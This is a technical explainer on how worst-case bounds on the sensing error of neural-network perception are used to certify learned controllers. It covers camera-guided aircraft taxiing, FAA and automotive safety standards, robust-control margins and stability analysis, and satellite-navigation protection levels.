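# Worst-case sensing-error bounds and the certification of learned controllers in aircraft and cars

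## Sensing error, safety margins and what certification asks for

A learned controller is a control system in which a trained model, usually a neural network, computes the command, the estimate of the vehicle's state, or both. Engineers use learned controllers largely to interpret camera images. It is hard to write explicit rules that convert a photograph of a runway into the aircraft's distance from the centreline, but a network can learn the conversion from examples. Its estimate is always somewhat wrong, by an amount that varies from image to image. Before approving a design that steers by these estimates, an aviation authority needs evidence that the errors will not put the aircraft off the runway, or will do so only very rarely.

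One way to supply that evidence is to set a limit on the sensing error, work out the worst the vehicle could do while every error stays within that limit, and compare the result with the safety margin. But a limit wide enough to hold in fog, at night and on an unfamiliar runway may be too wide for the calculation to rule out an accident.

### The control loop of a taxiing aircraft

The usual small example is an aircraft that taxis using a camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport at 5 metres per second, using images from a camera on the right wing. Other groups have worked on the same task, often with a different network and under the name TaxiNet.

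Two numbers describe the true state of the aircraft: its distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between the nose and the centreline. Together they make up the state x. The network's estimate is x + e, where e is the sensing error, the difference between the estimated state and the true one. A steering law turns the estimate into a command u, here the steering angle φ:

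φ = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ)

For every metre that the aircraft appears to be right of the line, the law steers 0.74 degrees left, and for every degree that the nose appears to point right it adds another 0.44. The vehicle's dynamics then turn the command into motion. Over a short time step Δt, with speed v and a distance L of 5 metres between the front and back wheels,

p ← p + v Δt sin θ  and  θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

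after which the camera takes another picture and the loop starts again.

The last component is the failure set, the states that count as an accident or a violation. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) verified a taxiing controller of this kind and counted every position 10 metres or more from the centreline as a failure. The failure set is a modelling choice, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) starts it at 8 metres and also includes heading errors beyond 35 degrees.

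In this loop, learned perception can turn images or other sensor data into a state estimate, and a network can also compute the command. In the taxiing case, only perception is learned, since the steering law is one line of arithmetic. In Lin and colleagues' second case, a simulated rover driving around obstacles, a network trained to imitate a conventional planner converts the estimated state into a turn.

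Sensing error is difficult to handle because it feeds back through the control loop. Suppose the aircraft is exactly on the centreline but the network estimates that it is 2 metres to the right. The control law commands about 1.5 degrees of left steering. If that command lasts a second, the nose swings about 1.5 degrees left and the aircraft starts to leave the line at roughly 13 centimetres per second. The next image is then taken from a slightly different place and angle, so the next error is different too. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a task in which new images keep arriving as the plane moves, and the estimate equals the true state only if the network is perfect. A test on a fixed set of photographs misses this feedback because no photograph in the set depends on the network's previous estimate.

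If the 2-metre error persists, the aircraft settles 2 metres left of the centreline, where its estimated position is zero. A persistent heading error also shifts it sideways by about 0.6 metres per degree (0.44 divided by 0.74). The harm from an error therefore depends on the steering law. When Lin and colleagues tried a much stronger response to estimated position, worst-case errors made the aircraft over-correct and run off the runway. With a very strong response to estimated heading, it drifted off course while the estimates showed it aligned. Other settings kept it on the runway under errors of the same size.

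### Bounds, reachable sets and conservatism

A sensing-error bound is a limit that engineers assume, or show, the sensing error will not exceed under stated conditions. The bound depends heavily on those conditions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compares runway-alignment networks by time of day. A network trained only on afternoon images had a mean squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night images, so a bound fitted to its afternoon errors would be no use at night. A bound therefore has to hold throughout the system's operational design domain, the conditions, such as weather, lighting and location, in which the system is approved to work.

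Designers can nearly always find some bound on the sensing error, but it may be too large to be useful. In the version of the task in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the designers normalise the network's output so that the estimate never leaves the safe range, yet the aircraft can still leave the taxiway. If the estimate and the true position both lie within 8 metres of the line, the error cannot exceed 16 metres, but that bound is useless for an aircraft with 8 metres of room. The same paper also analyses the aircraft with estimates that can be arbitrarily wrong, and under that assumption no steering law that relies on them can guarantee anything.

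Engineers work out what a bound implies by computing the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get to from given starting states under the allowed errors and disturbances. The safety margin is the distance between the worst of those states and the failure set. In other problems engineers measure the margin as gain, delay or time, and sometimes they measure it to the loss of stability instead of to the failure set. If the errors are constant, they can calculate the margin by hand. Errors of at most 3 metres in position and 5 degrees in heading leave the taxiing aircraft about 6 metres off the line, with 4 metres of margin. If both bounds double, the aircraft settles about 12 metres off the line, which is in the failure set. Errors that vary over time need a full reachability calculation.

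The exact worst case often can't be computed, so the usual substitute is an overestimate. Katz and colleagues divide the state space into small rectangular cells. For each cell, they compute the full range of commands the network could issue anywhere inside it, mark every cell the aircraft could be in one step later, and repeat. The real aircraft could never enter some of the marked cells. The method is sound because its bound never understates the true worst case of the model analysed. It is also conservative because the bound exceeds that worst case, and the smaller the excess, the tighter the bound. A cell that the method clears is therefore guaranteed safe, but a cell that it flags may be dangerous or may be an artefact of the overestimate.

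A sound proof holds only for the model it analyses. Katz and colleagues could not specify every pixel pattern that looks like a runway, so they trained a second network to generate plausible images, using 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre, but only for images the second network can generate.

The safety envelope is the region of states from which some command can still keep the vehicle out of the failure set. An aircraft 9.9 metres from the centreline with its nose pointing outward is outside this envelope because, although it is still on the runway, no command can keep it there. A run-time monitor is a simple, separately assured function that overrides the learned controller near the edge of the envelope.

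### What "safe" can mean

Engineers who call such a controller safe may have any of three claims in mind, and the differences are large.

A worst-case claim is that no error within the bound causes failure. In Lin and colleagues' full statement, the state stays outside the failure set at every time up to a fixed horizon, for every sequence of errors within the bound and every disturbance. The claim uses no probabilities. The analyst treats the errors as if an adversary had picked them, and the claim no longer applies once an error exceeds the bound.

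A probability claim is that errors exceed the bound with at most a stated probability. The related measure is coverage, the share of observed or future sensing errors that fall within a bound. Lin and colleagues set their bounds to cover chosen shares of the errors on simulated test images, but those bounds may cover a different share of the errors on a real runway. The unit is also easy to get wrong. At one image per second, a bound that covers 99.9% of images still leaves three or four exceedances an hour. Some authors attach the probability to the outcome instead. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel and starts the aircraft 5 metres off the line with a heading of 10 degrees. It finds that the aircraft does not meet the requirement of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres with at least 90% likelihood.

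A test record without failures can be weak evidence of safety, as Lin and colleagues show. For each starting state of their rover, they simulated 10,000 runs with randomly drawn estimation errors. The results stabilized within the first 1,000 runs, which would ordinarily reassure an engineer. Yet the simulations missed many starting states from which some sequence of permitted errors drives the rover into an obstacle. An exact calculation found such sequences. Random draws seldom produce a long series of errors that all push the same way. By a standard statistical rule, 10,000 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for errors that arise the way the test drew them.

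The worst-case claim and the probability claim together limit the chance of failure. If no sensing error within the bound causes a failure, and the chance that any error exceeds the bound during an hour is at most q, then the chance that sensing error causes a failure in that hour is at most q. The largest q an authority will accept depends on what happens when the controller fails.

### How severity sets the demand

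Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design complies with the safety rules for its type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, describes one accepted way to show compliance for aircraft systems. The manufacturer lists the failure conditions, which are harmful states that failures or design errors could cause, and classifies each by its effect. The class determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously the system must be developed. The letters in the last column are design assurance levels from industry guidelines that the FAA recognises.

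| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
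| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

According to the FAA, the figure of one in a billion dates from the 1960s, when the British authority was preparing to certify Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. It then assumed that each aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate equally among them, which allowed each condition one occurrence per billion flight hours.

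Besides setting a probability target, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, and it counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Paul and colleagues propose three cameras, each with its own perception network. If all three networks were trained on the same images, however, one unfamiliar pattern of light could cause errors in all three at once, so their failures might not be independent. A failure condition that arises only in one phase of flight, such as the roll after landing, must meet the target in that phase, without averaging over hours of cruise. The analysis should usually assume a probability of 1 that the aircraft will encounter weather its design allows for.

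The assurance levels exist because nobody can test a complex system exhaustively. The manufacturer must show, by planned and documented work, that it has found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Level A is the most demanding. Paul and colleagues assign it to their system, which steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown, because they class wrong steering there as catastrophic. Their earlier example of a learned component was assigned level D because its failure would have only minor consequences. The permitted probability of a catastrophic failure is a million times lower than that of a minor one. Classifying the severity of a given runway excursion takes judgement. Authorities from Brazil, Canada, Europe and the United States took up the question jointly in 2017, and CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* came out in 2024.

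Sensing error does not fit easily into this scheme. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and an error as a mistake by people, for instance in design or maintenance. When a network misjudges an ordinary image, no part has broken, and its designers may have made no identifiable mistake. Paul and colleagues deal with this by defining a wrong output on a normal input as a failure condition, which the requirements on the network or on downstream equipment must mitigate.

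The car industry splits the problem between two standards. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions. It assigns each hazard an integrity level from A to D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well a driver could control it. D is the most demanding level, the reverse of aviation's order. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, as when a working camera and a correctly running network miss a pedestrian in low sun. Most sensing error in a learned controller falls under ISO 21448.

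When a manufacturer cannot validate data or assumptions that are critical to the result, the FAA asks for extra conservatism in the analysis or design, or for a demonstration that the conclusion does not depend on them. For novel systems, it allows this conservatism to be relaxed later on the basis of experience in service. An authority therefore does not object to a bound just because it is loose, but the people who have to operate the aircraft do.

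### When a bound is usable

A controller must do more than stay out of the failure set, because one that never moved the aircraft would also keep it on the runway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for its taxiing network was to track the centreline to within 1.5 metres. For test runs that began up to 8 metres from the centreline, the researchers relaxed this requirement by giving the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there.

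A sensing-error bound is usable when the worst reachable state stays outside the failure set and the vehicle can still do its job. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A designer can make a very loose bound pass by slowing the aircraft to walking pace or restricting it to wide runways in clear daylight, and can make almost any controller pass by assuming smaller errors than it will encounter.

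## How robust control turns a bound on sensing error into a safety margin

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that studies how far a real system can depart from its design model before the control loop becomes unstable or misses its requirements. Engineers developed it to cope with wrong aerodynamic data, worn actuators and slow electronics, and much of it is older than learned perception. They can include a network's sensing error in the same calculations as another departure from the model, provided they can bound that error.

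### Gain, phase and delay margins

The oldest of these calculations treat the departure as a change to the signal travelling round the loop. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the lag, in degrees of a cycle, that can be added at the crossover frequency before the loop becomes unstable. At that frequency, a signal returns from one trip round the loop at its original size.

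The customary margins for flight control are 6 decibels of gain, a factor of two in either direction, and 45 degrees of phase. A 1975 US Air Force specification required them for most motions of an aircraft within its normal speed range. It allowed 4.5 decibels and 30 degrees for very slow motions, and required 8 decibels and 60 degrees at frequencies above the airframe's first bending mode. The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced that specification but is now inactive for new designs, which use the industry standard SAE AS94900. The 1975 figures came from experience with earlier successful aircraft, whose margins lay in the same range, and they had to cover the combined effect of modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear and maintenance mistakes.

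A delay of T seconds shifts the phase of a signal of frequency ω by ωT radians, so a loop's delay margin is its phase margin in radians divided by its crossover frequency. For a loop with 45 degrees (0.785 radians) of phase margin and a crossover at 2 radians per second, the delay margin is about 0.39 seconds. If a camera delivers two images a second and each command stays in force until the next image, holding the command acts like a delay of about 0.25 seconds. A network that needs another 0.15 seconds per image brings the total to 0.40 seconds, which exceeds the margin and makes the loop unstable.

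The taxiing Cessna can tolerate far more delay because its loop is slow. For small deviations, its crossover is near 0.46 radians per second and its phase margin is near 72 degrees, which gives a delay margin of about 2.7 seconds. Images may also arrive at uneven intervals, which a single delay figure does not describe. For irregular measurements, *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) estimates the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop settles.

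Classical gain and phase margins each vary one quantity at a time, so a loop that stays stable with a doubled gain or a 45-degree lag may not stay stable with half of each together. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) describe a stricter measure that multiplies the signal by any complex number inside a disk around 1. This changes the signal's size and timing together, and can do so in several channels at once. For a symmetric disk of size α, the guaranteed gain factor is (2 + α)/(2 − α) and the guaranteed phase is 2 arctan(α/2). A disk just large enough to guarantee a gain factor of two guarantees only 37 degrees of phase, so a designer who wants 45 degrees needs a larger disk. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) applies disk margins to loops in which a neural network computes the command, and also allows nonlinear perturbations.

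These margins cover only some of a camera's errors. A network whose readings are all 20% too high raises the loop gain by 20%, well within a 6-decibel margin, and a slow network adds lag. But a constant offset, like the 2-metre error in the taxiing example, changes neither gain nor lag, so the loop stays stable. To find out whether the aircraft stays on the runway, engineers need a bound on how far the errors can push it.

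### Optimal estimates and missing margins

Accurate estimates do not guarantee good margins either. The linear-quadratic regulator, a popular design method in the 1970s, minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. When the controller measures the full state exactly, the method guarantees 60 degrees of phase margin, and the loop stays stable if its gain rises by any factor or falls by up to half. In practice, an estimator usually has to reconstruct the state from noisy measurements. The Kalman filter is the statistically optimal estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise, but in 1978 John Doyle showed that combining it with the regulator leaves no guaranteed margins.

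His proof was an example with two states, one measurement and one command. The loop goes unstable once the actual gain exceeds the designed gain by a factor of

1 + 1/(df),  with  f = 2 + √(4 + q)  and  d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The designer's weight on deviations is q, and σ is the disturbance intensity the filter expects. When both equal 1, a gain error of 6% destabilizes the loop, and the delay margin is 0.13 seconds. When σ is raised to 10¹², a gain error of two parts in ten million destabilizes it. Doyle noted that engineers had often raised q or σ because they believed this made a design less sensitive, but in his example it made the design more sensitive.

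Doyle's warning applies to learned controllers that steer by estimated position. Neither an optimal estimator nor a low average error on test images guarantees a margin for the closed loop, so designers have to check the margins of each design separately.

### The small-gain theorem and the structured singular value

Robust control has a general way of making that check. The analyst cuts the loop into a known part, such as the vehicle with its steering law, and an uncertain part, such as the perception error. The gain of each part is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if

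γ₁ γ₂ < 1

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two gains. A disturbance shrinks by at least the factor γ₁γ₂ on each trip round the loop, so its total effect is at most 1 + γ₁γ₂ + (γ₁γ₂)² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ₁γ₂). The test needs to know nothing about the uncertain part except one number. For the same reason it can be very conservative, since it allows for the worst combination of size, direction and timing on every trip.

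Doyle's later structured singular value, written μ, recovers some of the lost information when a system has several separate uncertainties. The analyst writes the known part at each frequency as a matrix M and puts the uncertainties into a matrix Δ that has blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with that structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

and μ(M) = 0 if no such Δ exists. The determinant reaches zero when the loop is on the edge of instability. If the analyst scales every uncertainty to have size at most 1, the loop tolerates all of them exactly when μ stays below 1 at every frequency.

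Suppose one uncertainty disturbs a second with a gain of 10, but the second never disturbs the first. No signal can travel all the way around the loop, so the uncertainties cannot destabilise it, whatever their size, and μ is zero. The small-gain test uses only the gain of 10, so it permits uncertainties no larger than 0.1. Computing μ exactly becomes very hard as the number of blocks grows, so engineers usually compute an upper bound instead, which brings back some conservatism.

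### A loop with one state

The cost of knowing too little about a network is easiest to see in a loop small enough to solve by hand. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the line. The sensor reports x + e, where the error e never exceeds ē in size, and at every step the controller removes a fraction k of the reported distance:

x ← x − k(x + e) = (1 − k)x − ke

The next distance is at most |1 − k| times the present one plus kē. For k between 0 and 2, repeating the step gives a long-run bound of

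kē / (1 − |1 − k|)

The bound is ē at k = 1 and 3ē at k = 1.5. A constant error shifts the vehicle by only ē, whatever the value of k. The factor of 3 comes from an error that flips sign at every step, in time with the controller's over-corrections. The effects of all past errors then push the vehicle the same way, and they add up to 1.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 3 times ē.

Now let a network compute the correction, and suppose the analyst knows only that its output stays within δ|x + e| of k(x + e). The network's deviation can add up to δ(|x| + ē) to the distance at each step, and the long-run bound becomes

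(k + δ)ē / (1 − |1 − k| − δ)

The following results are for k = 1, sensing errors of up to 3 metres, and a failure set that starts 8 metres from the line.

| δ | Long-run bound | Worst distance for ē = 3 m | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ē | 3 m | 5 m |
| 0.2 | 1.5ē | 4.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.5 | 3ē | 9 m | none |
| 1 | no bound | unlimited | none |

The network may multiply its input by exactly 1, which would keep the vehicle within 3 metres in the long run. An analyst who can establish only δ = 0.5 must still refuse the certificate, because a network that multiplies by 1.5 also fits that description and would let the vehicle reach 9 metres. At δ = 1, the description even includes a network that never steers. The bound is tight for the whole set of networks that the analyst cannot rule out, but loose for the one in the vehicle. The analyst needs a more precise description of the network.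 Better sensor data would not help, since ē is the same in every row.

### Quadratic constraints on a network

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the single number with a separate inequality for every neuron. A common type of neuron passes its input ν through the function tanh, which flattens large values towards 1 or −1. The graph of tanh lies between two lines through the origin, one of slope α = 0 and one of slope β = 1, and a quadratic inequality captures that fact:

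(tanh ν − αν)(βν − tanh ν) ≥ 0

If the input never exceeds 0.6 in size, the graph lies in a much thinner wedge, with α at about 0.9.

The stability proof uses an energy-like function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is zero at the target state and grows in every direction away from it. A solver looks for the matrix P and for a non-negative weight λᵢ for each neuron such that

V(next x) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ × (left side of neuron i's inequality) < 0

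for every state except the target and every combination of neuron outputs, including combinations that the network could never produce. For the real network each term of the sum is zero or positive, so V has to fall at every step and the state approaches the target. The search is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably when it is not too large. If the solver finds no P, the loop may still be stable.

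The thin wedges are valid only while the neurons' inputs stay in the assumed range, so Yin and colleagues add a condition that keeps the inputs in that range throughout the certified region, an ellipsoid that the state cannot leave once inside. A wider range allows a larger ellipsoid but makes the wedges thicker, possibly so much that the proof fails.

In one example from Yin and colleagues, a network with two layers of 32 neurons steers a simulated car at 28 metres per second. They limit the steering angle to 30 degrees and allow unmodelled actuator behaviour to alter the command by up to 10%. They first certified a region using the wedges alone, then repeated the calculation for the same car and network with an extra constraint on each neuron, which uses the limits on the slope of tanh to link the neuron's behaviour at successive time steps. This raised the widest input range that the proof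 could handle from 0.67 to 1.4. At a fixed range of 0.6, the determinant they use to measure the certified region grew from 320,000 to 1.1 million, which means the four-dimensional ellipsoid had about 1.9 times the volume. The extra constraint also increased computing time, because it adds one state per neuron to the analysis.

The network in this example receives the true state, and the road is straight. The framework can represent delays, unmodelled dynamics and actuator limits through integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities on sums over time. But it assumes that every such perturbation is zero when its input is zero. A camera that gives an offset of 2 metres when the car is exactly on the line violates that assumption. For such errors, the analyst must bound the deviation, as in the scalar loop, as well as prove that the state settles.

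### A learned camera sensor inside a linear loop

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derived such a bound for the opposite arrangement, in which a conventional linear controller acts on the output of a learned camera sensor. They assume that the vehicle's dynamics are linear and known and, in the main analysis, that the image depends only on the state x, so a car's camera always records the same image at a given position and angle. The network's estimate is then Cx + e, where the matrix C selects the quantities the camera can measure, usually position, and e is the sensing error.

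Their model of the error e rests on smoothness. Near any training image, the error may change by at most S for each unit of distance that the state moves away, out to a radius r. If R₀ is the largest error on the training images themselves, then at a distance D from the nearest training state

size of e ≤ R₀ + S·D

To estimate S, the method samples further images densely around each training state and takes the steepest change in error that it finds. It then adds an allowance for what might happen between samples:

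S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ

where Ŝ is the observed value and ε the spacing of the samples. The constant L limits how fast the error can change anywhere in the neighbourhood, and τ is the least distance at which the steepest change occurs. Finer sampling shrinks the allowance, though the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. L and τ remain assumptions, and a sharp jump in error that falls between two samples would violate them without leaving any trace in the data.

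The error bound holds only near the training data, and the vehicle stays near the training data only if the errors are small. Dean and colleagues resolve this by treating the two statements as a loop. Let E be the largest error during a run, D now the farthest the vehicle gets from the training states, ρ the farthest it would get with perfect sensing, and Φ the gain from sensing error to state, which is the same kind of sum over past errors that gave the factor of 3 in the scalar case. Then

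E ≤ R₀ + S·D  and  D ≤ ρ + Φ·E

and substituting the second into the first gives

E ≤ (R₀ + Sρ) / (1 − SΦ)

as long as SΦ is below 1, which is the small-gain condition again. The resulting D must also stay within the radius r in which the slope limit applies. That holds when Φ ≤ (1 − ρ/r)/(S + R₀/r).

With R₀ = 0.3 metres, ρ = 0.5 metres, Φ = 2 and a slope of 0.2, the error stays below 0.67 metres and the vehicle stays within 1.83 metres of its training data. If the slope is 0.4, those limits rise to 2.5 and 5.5 metres, and at 0.5 there is no limit. A modest deterioration in the network, or in the analyst's estimate of it, can therefore remove the whole safety margin.

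Designers have some influence over Φ. Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis, a method that optimises the loop's responses instead of the controller's settings. Its unknowns are the effects of each past disturbance and sensing error on the state and the command. Any set of effects that satisfies certain linear equations corresponds to a controller that can be built, so the search is convex and the limit on Φ can be added as another constraint. Under the system's dynamics, the responses to sensing error and to changes in the desired path cannot both be made arbitrarily small, so a controller designed to tolerate camera errors may follow its path less closely.

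The experiments used small synthetic images of a blurry white circle and 800 × 600 pixel dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. For the driving views, they tested a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and a simplified visual-odometry system, which matches each new image against about 200 stored ones. They compared the robust controller with two standard designs that ignore how the error grows away from the training data. Across 200 runs per case, the robust controllers kept the system within a bounded neighbourhood of the training data, while the standard designs drove it away to where perception failed. Visual odometry may violate the smoothness assumption when feature matching fails, but the system still behaved safely under the robust controller.

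This is good evidence that the design method helps, but weaker evidence about cars, because the simulated vehicle moved as a point that accelerates independently in two directions, with no tyres or steering geometry. Each image was also determined by the vehicle's state alone, which leaves out changes of light and weather that mattered a great deal for the runway networks trained on afternoon images. Dean and colleagues report median errors and quartiles, so readers cannot tell how close the computed limit is to the error in the worst run.

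They address the criticism that small-gain arguments are too conservative. For a class of systems that includes a simple point mass, they prove that the condition on Φ cannot be relaxed, because under any weaker limit some error function with the permitted slope makes the target state unstable. As in the scalar loop, the condition is therefore not too conservative for the whole set of errors that the bound admits. A particular network whose errors point in harmless directions could be safe with a much larger Φ, but to show this the analyst would need to know more about the errors than their slope.

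### Later methods for learned loops

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, extended system level synthesis with camera input to vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. They compress each image to a few numbers with a pretrained vision network and a learned projection. The bound on the resulting error varies with the vehicle's state, so the planner can choose a route through places where the camera is more informative. The model includes a delay of one time step for image processing. At every step of the plan, each safety limit has to satisfy

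planned value + Σ (worst effect of each past disturbance + worst effect of each past sensing error) ≤ limit

so the planner subtracts the accumulated effect of the errors from the available room before it commits to a route. For linear dynamics this condition is exact, meaning that a plan meets it if and only if no permitted sequence of errors can break the limit. Nonlinear dynamics require a further allowance for the mismatch with a linear approximation, which makes the test conservative again.

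Leeman and colleagues tested the method with images on a simulated car, a simulated quadrotor and a small wheeled robot in the laboratory. In the laboratory, it avoided obstacles more reliably than the comparison methods. They also showed that the computation scales to a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables, although that test used partial state measurements instead of images. The guarantee is worst-case, but it depends on error bounds that the researchers calibrated from sampled data.

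Other groups have worked on how to describe the network. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses quadratic constraints to design controllers for systems in which the command multiplies the state, and notes that these constraints make the results conservative. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together, so that optimisation can be steered towards networks that are easy to certify. This method does not yet include the integral constraints that Yin and colleagues use to represent delays.

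The neuron-by-neuron test also requires a lot of computation for large networks. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that the test's main matrix grows with the total number of neurons, while a small-gain test with one number for the whole network scales easily but can be highly conservative. They propose a method between the two. The size of its control-analysis conditions depends only on the widths of the last two layers, so for a network of ten layers with 100 neurons each, the conditions involve 200 neurons instead of 1,000. The method summarises the earlier layers with estimates that need less computation, then refines those estimates in several rounds. It includes the small-gain test as a special case, and they report tighter bounds for large networks than earlier methods achieved.

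Wang and colleagues also compare pairs of runs instead of measuring deviations from a fixed target, because the constant terms in a trained network can shift the point at which the loop settles or remove it. If d and d′ are the inputs to two runs from the same starting state, and y and y′ the outputs, they look for the smallest γ such that

Σ |y − y′|² ≤ γ Σ |d − d′|²

When the input is sensing error and one of the runs has none, this inequality limits how much the errors can alter the vehicle's path. However, it limits only the sum of squared deviations over the whole run, and an aircraft must not cross the runway's edge even once. With γ = 4, a sensing error of 1 metre that lasts 100 steps allows a sum of 400, so the inequality alone does not rule out a single deviation of 20 metres.

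## Error bounds already in service: satellite-navigation protection levels and safe following distances

Robust-control calculations require a bound on sensing error as an input. Aviation has had one for satellite navigation since 2003, when a North American system began sending error limits to aircraft in real time. For cars, the company Mobileye has proposed a minimum following distance based on a similar worst-case calculation, and its test fleet was using the rule by 2019. The two cases indicate how much evidence a bound needs and which assumptions it depends on most, although neither bound was designed for a neural network.

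### Protection levels and alert limits

A GPS receiver infers its distances to several satellites from the travel times of their signals, then calculates its position from those distances. GPS occasionally gives a badly wrong position without warning, and its designers did not intend it for operations in which such an error could kill people. Augmentation systems exist to catch these errors. According to *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, a textbook chapter on Stanford University's website, the North American system, WAAS (Wide Area Augmentation System), has 38 ground stations at precisely surveyed positions. Master stations compare the ground stations' satellite measurements with the expected values, then compute corrections and limits on the remaining error. Geostationary satellites relay both to aircraft. If a limit becomes unsafe to rely on, the system has about six seconds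 to warn the aircraft.

The receiver uses this information to compute a protection level, which is a bound on its position error. The true error should exceed this bound without warning only with a tiny stated probability. The receiver recalculates this sensing-error bound continually as the satellites move and conditions change, and compares it with the alert limit, the largest position error that the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the aircraft is not allowed to use the guidance for that operation, even if its actual position error is only a few centimetres.

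The FAA's performance standard for WAAS, *Global Positioning System* (2008), sets alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically for LPV (localizer performance with vertical guidance) runway approaches. These limits allow a descent to 250 feet above the ground, where the pilot must either see the runway well enough to land or abandon the approach. The trade magazine GPS World reports a vertical limit of 35 metres for LPV-200, which allows a descent to 200 feet. Europe's EGNOS system began offering an LPV-200 service in 2015.

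The calculation begins with the error in the distance to each satellite i. Its variance is the sum of four terms:

σᵢ² = σ²(satellite clock and orbit) + σ²(ionosphere) + σ²(troposphere) + σ²(receiver)

The ionosphere is the electrically charged upper atmosphere and the troposphere is the lowest layer, and both delay the signals. The receiver puts the values 1/σᵢ² on the diagonal of a matrix W, and the directions to the satellites into a matrix G. Then

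P = (GᵀWG)⁻¹  and  vertical protection level = 5.33 × √P₃₃

where P₃₃ is the variance of the vertical position error. Satellites bunched in one part of the sky give a larger P₃₃ than satellites spread across it, even if each distance is equally accurate. Doubling the number of measurements cuts the protection level by roughly 30%.

The multiplier comes from the permitted risk, which is 1 in 10 million per 150-second approach. The standard allots 98% of that risk to vertical errors. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, up or down, with that probability, so the vertical multiplier is 5.33. The remaining 2% gives a horizontal multiplier of 6. For less precise approaches, the horizontal multiplier is 6.18, although the permitted risk implies 6.21. The two values differ by less than 0.5%, and according to the chapter the reason for the discrepancy is not known.

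If the standard deviation of the vertical error is 5 metres, the protection level is 26.7 metres. This is below the 35-metre limit, so the aircraft may fly an LPV-200 approach. At 7 metres the protection level is 37.3 metres, which rules out LPV-200 but still allows an ordinary LPV approach to 250 feet. LPV-200 is available up to a standard deviation of about 6.6 metres.

### Overbounding

The multiplier of 5.33 is correct only for Gaussian errors, and real errors are more often very large than a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of them would predict. Engineers allow for this by overbounding, which means replacing the real distribution with a wider Gaussian. They choose its standard deviation σ so that, for every error size x that matters,

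P(|real error| > x) ≤ P(|Gaussian error with standard deviation σ| > x)

If a sensor's error is below 1.96 metres in 95% of readings and below 6.58 metres in 99.9%, a Gaussian with σ = 1 metre matches the 95% figure but puts the 99.9% figure at only 3.29 metres. Covering the larger errors requires a σ of at least 2 metres, which overstates typical errors by a factor of two. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* checks measured ionospheric delays for this mismatch by dividing their 95% level by 1.96 and their 99.9% level by 3.29. The two results would be equal if the delays were Gaussian, but they differ, and the difference is larger on days when the ionosphere is disturbed.

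Engineers accept the extra width because Gaussians are easy to combine. The variances of independent errors add, so a receiver can combine four kinds of error for each satellite using a few broadcast numbers, which matters because the channel carries only 250 bits per second. The combined Gaussian still overbounds the total error if the errors are independent and each has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. Errors with a common cause can make this bound invalid. WAAS therefore also computes the position error at each ground station from the corrected signals and raises the limits or withdraws a satellite if the combined error is larger than the separate limits imply.

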